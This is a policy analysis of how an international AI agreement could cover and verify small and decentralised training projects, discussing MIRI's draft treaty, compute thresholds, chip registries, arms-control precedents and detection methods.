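If an agreement doesn't need a guarantee that covers every developer, its drafters have to decide whom to cover. They have roughly four options: name the frontier companies, exempt everyone who trains below a set amount of compute, regulate chips regardless of who owns them, or make the forbidden acts a crime for everyone. Drafters can combine these, and MIRI's draft uses the last three.

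### Four ways to draw the line

An agreement that names specific companies burdens the fewest people. Belfield thinks international rules can concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has six to 59 manufacturers. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, which is a reason to put duties directly on the laboratories.

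But a list of named developers goes out of date, and a government that wanted to cheat could fund a company that wasn't on it. After a halt, the largest unlisted developer would have a strong incentive to continue and would eventually have the most advanced models. Belfield assumes that no academic group, open-source group or start-up can afford a frontier training run, and he concedes that his proposals would be much less convincing if training methods or distributed training advanced far enough.

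A compute threshold avoids the need to name developers, because the rules cover anyone who crosses it. The policy writer Dean Ball explained why thresholds are hard to set in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually catches start-ups. Raising it to spare them exempts small models that can do what large ones did a few years earlier. Ball's example is GPT-4, which models with eight billion parameters matched on key tests within 18 months. He still thinks thresholds are a reasonable temporary way to pick out the four or so largest companies.

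Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the agreement's purpose. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. A government that wants to monitor the frontier can raise its threshold each year and leave universities exempt. A government that wants to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands has to lower the threshold, which will cover more small developers each year. MIRI has the second aim, so Ball's dilemma doesn't refute its draft, but it does show that the burden would fall on smaller developers.

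A limit on chips applies whatever the owner uses them for, whether training a model, running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. This makes the rule hard to evade by relabelling the work, but it also affects many people who have no interest in training AI, as well as most universities with a shared cluster. Ball wrote that most had at best a few hundred AI chips for the whole faculty, which is small by industry standards but far above MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

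The fourth option can cover everyone without a register or an inspectorate. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with fewer than 150,000 people, has done this for chemical weapons. Its law, published on the legal database PacLII, applies to "any person" who intentionally or recklessly makes one of the most dangerous chemicals without official consent. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of $100,000.

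An equivalent AI law would apply to an anonymous hobbyist as fully as to OpenAI. It would work mainly by deterrence, since the police usually act only after a violation has been discovered. People also need to be able to tell when they are about to break the law. This is easy with a high compute threshold, because nobody performs 10²⁴ FLOP by accident, and much harder with a vague ban on dangerous fine-tuning. Ball warns that governments that try to control all AI development may repeat the "War on Drugs" and drive much of it into hiding. The risk is greatest when a law forbids things that thousands of people already do at home.

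### How MIRI's draft would treat real projects

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is probably the strictest design anyone has worked out in detail. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first show an international office all the code, all the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing on site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.

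Governments would also have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips, into monitored facilities. A large data centre could become a monitored facility without moving its chips. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to send the chips to someone else's building and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider onerous because cloud customers already work this way. The draft would not restrict consumer computers.

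Chips in different places can count as one cluster if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the machines are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI chose the 25-gigabit threshold because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Members of a volunteer network may each have a much slower connection, so a government would probably need the second test to be sure of covering the network. That test is harder to apply, because an inspector has to know what the machines are doing rather than just measure the connection between them.

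The table shows how the draft would have treated three projects from earlier sections. A list of frontier companies would have missed all three.

| Run | Training compute | Training rule | Hardware, in H100-equivalents | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's largest | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 1,500 | Monitored facility required |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Approval required | About 300, with about 18 per participant | Each participant over the limit |
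| Pluralis-8B | About 3 × 10²² FLOP | Approval required | About 41 | Network over the limit, home machines under it |

The hardware figure for Pluralis-8B comes from its speed. Avraham and colleagues report about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 for every trillion operations a second of pooled capacity. That implies a total of roughly 40,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to 41 H100s. A capture of the run's dashboard, which Pluralis published, shows a smaller network of about 29 H100-equivalents, with the company supplying 92% of the capacity. Its own machines came to about 26 H100-equivalents, which would have put Pluralis over the limit at that point even without volunteers.

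The draft would also catch some modest academic projects. *SHARE* (2026) describes language models for the social sciences and humanities. The larger one has 14 billion parameters and had read 96 billion tokens at about 15% of its training. If it reads 640 billion in all, the full run will take:

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

The researchers began on eight A100s, older Nvidia chips with a combined speed of about two or three H100s, and continued on the Dutch supercomputer Snellius. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would have had to visit and sign a form before the researchers could train their model for humanities scholars. The international office could exempt work it considered safe, but only if someone applied for the exemption.

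Marin would find some of this paperwork easy. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), written by one of the project's founders, describes a run at about ten times the lower threshold. The team published its prediction of the model's final error before training started. A project that already commits publicly to what it will train and how well the model should perform could send the same information to an inspector.

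The draft is stricter about models that predate the agreement, limiting their further training to 10²³ FLOP. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, reports that the Swiss AI group behind Apertus, an open-source model with 70 billion parameters, trained it on two trillion more tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A new model trained with this much compute would need approval, but the draft would forbid the same update to Apertus.

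A project can also comply with the training rule but break the chip rule. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a test run from September 2026 with a 13-billion-parameter model and 62.4 billion tokens. The run used about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the lower threshold, so Pluralis could have trained the model without permission. But if the network's machines together exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, the run would have broken the chip rule.

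### What an exempt site can do in a year

A site with exactly 16 H100-equivalents doesn't have to move into a monitored facility. If its chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which is realistic for ordinary training, in one year they perform:

16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they achieve and the number of seconds in a year gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the site would pass the level at which training requires approval after 18 days and the cap on further training of older models after six months, but it would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions about speed, it would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

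An owner who ignored the law could therefore use a building that no inspector visits to do much of the training that MIRI wants to supervise. Scher and colleagues accept this. They expect that people could reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips, and rely on the limit of 16 to make the upper one impractical.

Drafters could make the limits match by shrinking the exempt site, but to keep it below 10²² FLOP a year they would have to allow less than one H100. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips. Drafters could instead raise the approval threshold to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the most an exempt site can do in a year. SHARE and Pluralis-8B would no longer need permission, and inspectors could spend their time on projects they had some chance of finding. However, MIRI wants to monitor medium-sized runs partly to see how fast training methods are improving, and a higher threshold would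 give less warning of that progress.

MIRI's draft leaves a larger gap by setting no limit on the number of exempt chips in a country. Five full sites, with about $2.5 million worth of chips in total, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 1,000 could perform 2 × 10²⁶. The draft forbids owners from networking sites for one job or moving chips to escape monitoring, but each site would look lawful until someone did so.

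The owners might not need a network, because they could take turns training the same model, as was done with Teutonic-I. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it doesn't specify when a series of runs by different people counts as one. A treaty would need to count the compute from all the runs together.

### How arms control treats small quantities

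Arms-control treaties have long had to deal with laboratories that handle tiny amounts of dangerous material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites under agreements based on its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 37 lets a state ask for exemptions from inspection but limits the total exempted nationwide at any time. The limits are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural or slightly depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of more depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. The IAEA's board can raise these limits for all states.

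Enriched uranium counts towards the kilogram according to how enriched it is:

- at 20% enrichment or more: counted weight = weight × enrichment
- below 20%: counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 0.9 kilograms. A kilogram enriched to 5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, counts as only 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 kilograms, so a country could exempt up to 80 kilograms of uranium at that level. In the United States, the government requests each exemption from the IAEA. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, requires the exempt material to stay within the agreed limits, so the government has to keep a running total.

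The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for small quantities applies to each laboratory separately. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a laboratory to make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The laboratory doesn't have to declare this or admit inspectors. A laboratory that makes between 100 grams and ten kilograms needs its government's approval and is subject to declarations and inspections.

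The convention also bars each state from holding more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, or acquiring more than one tonne in a year. The small laboratories formally count towards these limits, and it would take more than 10,000 of them to reach one tonne. But they report nothing to the inspectors, so outsiders can't check how much they contribute.

If a rule lets each of n sites hold an amount x without inspection, the exempt total is n × x, and anyone can increase it by opening another site. A national ceiling fixes the total however many sites there are. If that ceiling is lower than the amount needed for a weapon, all the exempt users in the country could pool their material and still not have enough. The nuclear rule meets this condition for plutonium, because the exemption stops at one kilogram and the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about eight. The chemical rule is weaker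 because its limit applies to each laboratory separately. A hundred cooperating laboratories could make nearly ten kilograms a year without inspection, although a single laboratory making that much would have to let inspectors in.

An AI agreement could copy the nuclear rule by capping the exempt chips in each country, but the cap couldn't be as strict. At 40% of peak speed, 80 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A good gaming card has perhaps a sixth of an H100's speed, so if a country's allowance were equivalent to 80 H100s, about 500 gamers would use it up.

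A more practical ceiling would count only data-centre chips, whose sales MIRI already wants governments to monitor, though it would miss networks of gaming cards. If a country were allowed 8,000 H100s outside monitored facilities, enough for 500 full exempt sites, the chips could together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Unlike the nuclear ceiling, this one would allow far more than a violation requires, but it would give a rival a worst-case figure to compare with its own capacity before signing.

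The chemical treaty's exemption for small laboratories also has a limit worth copying. It doesn't apply to "protective purposes", such as work on defences against chemical weapons, which a military laboratory would probably claim to be doing. An AI agreement could similarly deny its small-site exemption to armed forces, ministries and frontier companies. A rival would then have less reason to fear that 500 small laboratories were really one government project.

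### The cost to competition and open science

A cap on new training protects the companies that trained their models before it. Under MIRI's draft, xAI could keep selling Grok 4, which was trained with about 500 times the permitted compute, but no newcomer could train a rival of the same size. An agreement that names the companies it covers has the opposite effect, because it restrains the leaders but not their competitors. Customers benefit, but investors have a reason to move their money to companies outside the agreement.

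Belfield argues that compute thresholds place a light burden on industry, since only organisations rich enough to buy enormous amounts of compute have to comply. That is true of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold he had in mind, but a 10²² FLOP threshold would also burden groups like SHARE, which depended on donated chips and has no compliance department.

Academic researchers would lose time, and they could use only approved methods in supervised runs, although trying new methods is often the purpose of their research. Some would also lose access to data. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training can use private records, such as conversations or readings from cars, without the owners handing them to anyone. Hospitals in several countries could train a model together this way while each kept its patients' files. Under MIRI's draft, their machines might count as one cluster, and officials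 from two foreign governments could ask to see the data.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the general point that controls on which systems people develop hinder good uses as well as bad ones. They also think such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Governments could reduce these losses by giving academics time on monitored machines. The slides *boom scaling laws workshop 2025* (2025) describe a project with a European grant of 250,000 H100-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The researchers planned to use it to train a 14-billion-parameter model. In tests, each chip performed about 336 trillion operations a second, so the grant was worth:

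250,000 × 3,600 × (3.36 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

With 400 chips, the maximum for one job, the researchers could use up the grant in 26 days. An exempt site would need about a year and a half to do the same work, so a researcher who wanted to train a model of this size would have a good reason to choose the supervised machine.

Such a machine is also easy to supervise. The researchers had no internet access from it and only three months to use their allocation, so the centre knew when the work would end and could be fairly sure that it wasn't part of an outside network. SHARE's researchers trained on Snellius for five days at a time and adjusted the settings after each run, so an inspector could regularly check the results.

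The cost would be modest for a government. Providing a hundred grants of this size each year would take about 2,900 H100s running continuously. At the price MIRI gives for 16 of them, the chips would cost roughly $90 million, before buildings, electricity and staff.

The main objection is that researchers would depend on whoever allocates computing time. A committee might favour famous universities or refuse a project that embarrassed the government. The agreement could require centres to accept any lawful run within their capacity, decide by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal. Hobbyists would benefit only if centres also accepted individuals. Supervising the machine wouldn't determine what happens to the finished weights, so a treaty that restricted publication would need a separate rule for academics who want to release their models.

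### Leaving small developers out and preparing for what they build

Some writers would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict small developers. Toner accepts much of the case for restricting access to AI. She thinks AI could make attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to keep a given capability from everyone indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

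Her argument rests on falling costs. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium, at lower enrichment, every year. Governments could begin by guarding a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that AI is more like this than like real nuclear weapons, because something that needed a world-class cluster often runs on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

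Toner proposes preparing defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone else. Governments can see from the frontier model what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. They could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying the open release of models that have them.

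Kryś and colleagues take a similar view of decentralised training, saying that governments may not need to intervene at all if networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve enough. Ball goes further and thinks policymakers should assume by default that they don't control AI, and should build institutions that can keep order anyway.

Whether this would work depends on the length of the buffer, which differs greatly between kinds of developer. Projects that train from scratch, such as Marin and the networks, are probably years behind the frontier, which might be enough time to replace vulnerable software or build a vaccine factory. Open-weight models from large companies are only three to seven months behind. In that time a hospital might update its computers, but nobody could develop and distribute a new vaccine. The case for leaving independent developers outside an agreement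 is therefore much stronger if the agreement also delays companies' release of powerful weights, because otherwise hobbyists would have near-frontier models long before the defences were ready.

Scher and colleagues reply that defence may fail however long people prepare. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Others may eventually favour the defender, but only after a dangerous period, for example if AI can break into computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them. A superintelligent system might also invent methods of attack that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

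They don't show that it is so likely. Their weakest example is computer security, because a government that gives defenders early access to the best models can shorten the dangerous period. Biology is a stronger example, because a virus can spread faster than people can make a treatment. Their strongest argument is about superintelligence, and Toner doesn't dispute it. She limits her case to people who misuse AI and says she is much less optimistic about adapting to machines more capable than humans. She also warns that adaptation could fail against misuse if AI advances very quickly.

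Both sides of the disagreement over small developers could therefore accept an exemption for people who can build only models that society can cope with. They would disagree about how long that will remain true of someone with 16 H100s. If training methods keep improving, the exemption will cover more capable models every year, so an agreement needs a way to shrink it. MIRI's draft lets the head of the international office change the compute thresholds or the size of an exempt cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, votes to keep it.

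## How compliance by small developers could be verified

Whether an agreement exempts small developers or binds them by criminal law, someone has to check what they do. National officials look for projects that break the rules, and other governments check that those officials are doing so. Harack and colleagues call it direct verification when a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself, and indirect verification when it examines the national regulator. Governments already use indirect verification in aviation, shipping and finance. For example, members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) send experts to evaluate one another's controls on money laundering.

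Harack and colleagues expect states to prefer direct verification when checking others, because it gives more reliable information, and indirect verification when being checked, because it protects their secrets. For small developers the choice is mostly practical. Foreign inspectors can visit a country's largest data centres but not every laboratory and home, so they have to rely on the national regulator and find ways to test it. Scher proposes sting operations, partly to catch chip owners who are willing to rent to forbidden projects. With the host's consent, foreign inspectors could use the same technique to test the regulator, for example by arranging 20 suspicious rentals and counting how many it noticed. That count would be better evidence of how well the regulator detects violations than its budget or the text of its statute.

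No such test can prove that a country has no hidden projects. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can easily show what a declared team is doing but would find it very hard to show that no other team exists.

### Six layers built for large projects

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for checking compliance with an AI agreement. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that one layer may catch a violation that another misses. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they see this limit as partly an advantage because it leaves governments less room to overreach. The table shows how their analysis applies to smaller projects.

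| Layer | How it works | One small site | A network of many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | Possible if the chip has the features | Fails if members use ordinary graphics cards |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Possible if someone installs one | Fails for the same reason |
| Sensors | Officials compare power use with the declared work | Too imprecise | Too imprecise |
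| Whistleblowers | Insiders report violations | Weak, because few people know | Stronger, because many people know |
| Interviews | Officials question staff | Weak | Stronger, once officials have found some members |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages and recruit sources | Weak | Stronger |

The three technical layers all need equipment at a site that officials already know about. To find an unknown project, officials have to rely on people, purchases and whatever the project makes public.

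### Projects that announce themselves

Some developers make their work public, so inspectors would not have to search for it. Foreign officials could have followed Marin's training run on its public dashboard as easily as American ones. Scher notes that people who defy a ban for ideological reasons may also publish their results or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its inspection work, and an AI agency could do the same with code repositories and training logs. This would cost little more than the analysts' salaries and would not intrude on anyone, because the developers chose to publish.

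Stopping the project is harder, and a public log helps the foreign government with this too. The foreign government can send the home state a link to the dashboard, ask it to act by a certain date, and then watch whether the training stops. If the run depends on services in several countries, it can send the same notice to each country's government, and no government that receives the notice can then say it didn't know.

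A published log contains only what its owners choose to include. A laboratory could publish an approved run and carry out another in private, so inspectors would still need to compare the published compute with the records of whoever supplied the chips. Developers who are open today may also not stay open under a ban. Marin publishes its work partly because publication is legal and brings in collaborators. If the same work became a crime, some developers would stop, and others might continue without publishing. This is a practical reason to let open projects continue, subject to conditions, where the risk allows it, since developers with permission have less reason to hide their work.

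### Registering chips and checking where they are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (MIRI, 2026) warns that training spread across small sites could escape thresholds based on site size. Its recommended countermeasures include chip tracking and whistleblowing.

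A registry would track each chip from the factory through every sale to its destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the entries, using inspections, cameras and identity numbers that are hard to fake. Chips sold before the registry began are a problem because officials would have to work out where they went.

Inspectors can confirm a chip's location in person, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately if governments allowed access. Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart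 expect this method to need chips with better protection against tampering.

Random checks are better at finding large diversions than small ones. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, 80 of them have gone missing, and inspectors check 10,000 at random. They would have a 55% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 16 were missing, the chance would be 15%.

MIRI's draft would leave sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents off the register, so the register would contain no information about what their owners do. Sales records could still show that one buyer had acquired many small lots, but they would show much less about a network of gaming computers. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but that covering them would bring a "staggering" number of chips into the system. Millions of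 gamers would have to register to catch a few who might join a forbidden project.

A registry limited to data-centre chips would mostly mean paperwork and occasional visits for businesses and universities. Armed forces would object more strongly, because a list of their chips could help an enemy choose targets. Ordinary owners have less to fear from revealing where their chips are, though a hobbyist with a cluster at home would be giving the government a home address.

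### Inspections at short notice

In a challenge inspection, one state asks to inspect a specific site in another at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right at any facility in any member state, and the host can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used it, so nobody knows how well it would work in a serious dispute. No AI agreement yet has an equivalent. Scher and colleagues consider such inspections critical to their draft, because without a credible threat of detection each side may expect the other to cheat.

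An inspector who reaches a small laboratory can count the chips, see how they are connected and compare them with the register. Finding out what the chips did last month is harder. Researchers usually keep notes, code and records of their experiments, so searching their files may reveal this, but it is much more intrusive than counting chips. An inspector could also miss the hardware altogether in a large building, since 16 H100s fit into two servers.

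Inspections can't be the main way to find small projects, because somebody must first suspect a particular address. Harack and colleagues think inspectors couldn't frequently check even the millions of chips in known data centres. Inspecting a home by mistake also does more harm than inspecting a data centre by mistake, because it exposes a family's private life, while inspectors at a data centre would see little besides the equipment they came to examine.

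Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would make it harder for a state to demand access for an unrelated purpose, such as spying on a rival company, and harder for the host to protect a favoured project. For a private house, the agreement could let local police do the search while a foreign inspector watches, so that residents keep their ordinary legal rights.

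### Rewards for whistleblowers

The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects as a result. It also lets them report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. Scher reports that the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 and considers it a direct model for an AI agreement. He suggests adding guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

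Offering people who report violations a share of the penalty would often be a poor incentive when the violator is a small developer, because a hobbyist or volunteer project may have no money to pay a large fine. Governments would have to offer fixed rewards from a common fund instead. To discourage invented accusations, they could pay only when investigators independently confirm the accusation, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

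Whether anyone can report a forbidden training run depends on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Marin has ten full-time staff, and a hobbyist may have told nobody. A decentralised network, however, has to recruit contributors. If it is open to anyone, an official can join and see what it asks its members to do. But members may know one another only by user name, so a report could prove that a forbidden run exists without revealing where most of it is taking place.

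People outside a project may also notice it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions contractors and local residents. An electrician who installs unusual wiring could be a useful source, but a government that pays neighbours to report one another will also get reports about people who mine cryptocurrency or just own a lot of computers.

Experts disagree about how far an agreement can rely on whistleblowing. Scher ranks it, with intelligence gathering, as probably the most effective way to detect covert projects. Harack and colleagues think methods that depend on personnel are too unreliable to support an agreement alone, because a state can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep them away from inspectors. Their objection is strong for state projects but weaker for private ones, because a private developer can't vet staff like an intelligence agency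 or stop them from going to the police, and the home government wants their reports. Whistleblowing is therefore more useful to a government looking for covert projects in its own country than to a rival that suspects that government of running one.

### Following money and purchases

Most small projects have to buy or rent something. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, and customs data can show where imported components went. Cloud companies have even better evidence, because their billing records already show which chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for regulation today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and not chips that people own themselves.

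A cloud company could add up each customer's chip-hours and alert officials when the total approached a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. To recognise a customer who used several companies, officials would need to combine the companies' records, and each company would need to know who its customers were. Ansari expects such identity checks to be feasible in the near term. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required them for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The order's reporting rule for cloud clusters would have missed small developers anyway, because it applied only to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

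Electricity bills are less helpful. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which an electricity company could notice. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. Even when a site's power use is unusually high, a meter reading alone doesn't show whether the site is training AI or running a climate simulation.

Searching large numbers of records for a few offenders produces many false alarms. Suppose officials screen 10,000 small clusters, ten of which are breaking the rules, with a method that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. They would flag nine offenders and about 100 innocent owners. Ansari found no published study that measures the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so nobody can say whether 1% is realistic. Officials should therefore respond to an alert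 by asking questions or requesting records before they conduct a search.

Foreign governments can gather intelligence without the home state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. But a government may hesitate to share evidence that could reveal its source. It might tell the home state only that a particular warehouse should be inspected, and leave local officials to gather evidence they can use in court.

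### How small chances of detection add up

These methods may each have only a small chance of finding any one site, but a project with many sites gives them many chances. If each of n sites has a probability p of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, then:

probability of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose inspectors visit 50 of a country's 2,500 small sites each year, chosen at random, and always recognise a violation when they see one. Each site then has a 2% chance of discovery. For a project with 100 sites:

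1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The project would have an 87% chance of losing at least one site within a year. A developer with a single site would have a 2% chance, and its cumulative chance would take 34 years to reach 50%. A project spread across multiple sites is therefore easier to discover than one with a single site, even though each site is just as small.

The 87% depends on the chances being independent. They nearly are when inspectors choose sites at random, but other methods tend to succeed or fail at all the sites together. If every site uses a kind of chip that the registry doesn't cover, checking the registry a hundred times is no better than checking it once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that officials' methods can't detect this kind of project at all, and a 20% chance that they work and find each site with a probability of 10%. The average is still 2% per site, but the chance of finding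 any of the 100 sites is now:

0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.20

Officials who relied on the first calculation would think they had an 87% chance when they really had 20%. They can reduce this risk by using methods that would fail for different reasons. For example, a former member can report a network even if none of its chips are in a registry.

Finding one site may not end the project. Investigators may be able to trace the other sites through messages, payments or shared suppliers, or they may find only one contributor who knows nobody else involved. If the network can replace that contributor, training will continue.

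### Telling a private project from a government one

When a rival state discovers a forbidden project, it will next ask whether the host government backed it. A private violation may show only that the police missed something, but if the government secretly backed the project, it never intended to comply, and the rival has to ask what else that government is hiding.

Baker and colleagues suggest using who reports a violation as evidence of whether the host government was involved. A government can be expected to notice a project on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the project promptly, the developer probably acted alone, but if it says nothing, the government comes under suspicion.

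Inferring a government's involvement from its silence works well for large projects, because it is hard to believe that a government failed to notice 5,000 chips running for six months. A government could easily be unaware of 16 chips in a university basement, so its silence about them is weak evidence that it was involved. But a project that small also matters less to a rival, unless it is one of many.

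A government's slow response to a prohibited AI project is weak evidence that it secretly backs the project, because many governments are slow. Suppose a rival initially thinks one in ten such projects has secret government backing, and that police respond slowly to 60% of the backed projects and 20% of the private ones. Out of 100 projects, six backed ones and 18 private ones would get a slow response. A slow response would therefore raise the rival's estimate from 10% to 25%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation.

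Investigators would learn more by asking where the project's chips came from, who paid for them, where the staff worked before and who received the finished model. They could apply FATF's test for decentralised finance, which identifies anyone with control or sufficient influence, to a ministry as well as a founder. If officials could pause the training, choose its data or use the model before anyone else, the government probably controlled the project, even if the project claimed to be independent.

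Public funding alone is weak evidence that a government directs a project, since governments fund much university research without directing it. The EUROPA consortium trains on a state-owned supercomputer, but it won access in an open competition and has described its plans publicly. A project that used state-owned chips without appearing in any record of how they were allocated would be far more suspicious.

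The best test may be how a government responds when its rival asks for help. A government with nothing to hide can let foreign inspectors examine the hardware and payment records and interview the staff, who could then contradict the official account. Refusal doesn't prove guilt, because governments also refuse in order to protect unrelated secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. An agreement can reduce this ambiguity by limiting inspectors to specified records and sites, which a government would have less excuse to withhold.

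These measures would not expose every disguised project. A state could report a few real amateurs to look diligent while protecting its own programme. Rivals therefore need to check large government and military facilities directly, instead of inferring what happens there from how the state treats hobbyists.

### How large an undetected project could be tolerable

No agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, as Harack and colleagues observe, so states have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. They joined the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. For AI, the answer depends on what a hidden project could achieve before somebody found it:

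chips needed = compute to reach the dangerous level ÷ (yearly compute per chip × years before discovery)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year. The table shows how many H100s a project would need to reach each of two compute levels before it is discovered.

| Time before discovery | H100s needed for 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | H100s needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
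|---|---|---|
| Three months | 320 | 160,000 |
| One year | 80 | 40,000 |
| Three years | 27 | 13,000 |

If states mainly fear that a rival will overtake the frontier, they can tolerate quite large private projects. If they also expect to find a project within a year and want a tenfold margin for error, they could accept that they might miss anything below 4,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues' six layers are meant to catch projects above that size, though the technical layers still need years of development.

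To prevent any training run above MIRI's cap, states could let a project go undetected for a year only if it used fewer than 80 H100s. MIRI expects detection to become quite difficult below 100 H100s, so its cap is close to the limit of what inspectors could enforce. Faster detection would help as much as more sensitive detection, because a project found within three months instead of a year could be four times as large without exceeding the cap.

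The tolerable size also shrinks as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would fall from 4,000 H100s to about 150 after three years. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold capability at a fixed level indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to monitor frontier AI while society prepares defences. Slower research would give states more time, but they would still need to revise the figure.

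These numbers apply only to models that developers train from scratch. Inspectors couldn't realistically find someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few chips, so states would have to address that risk before a company releases the weights.

### What a state should do when it finds one

The home government should first stop the training and secure the weights, including any copies on rented servers. It should preserve the logs, payment records and hardware before questioning the developers at length, since other states will want evidence of how far the project got. If contributors or copies are in other countries, it has to warn those governments immediately. A week's delay could let someone publish the model or restart the run.

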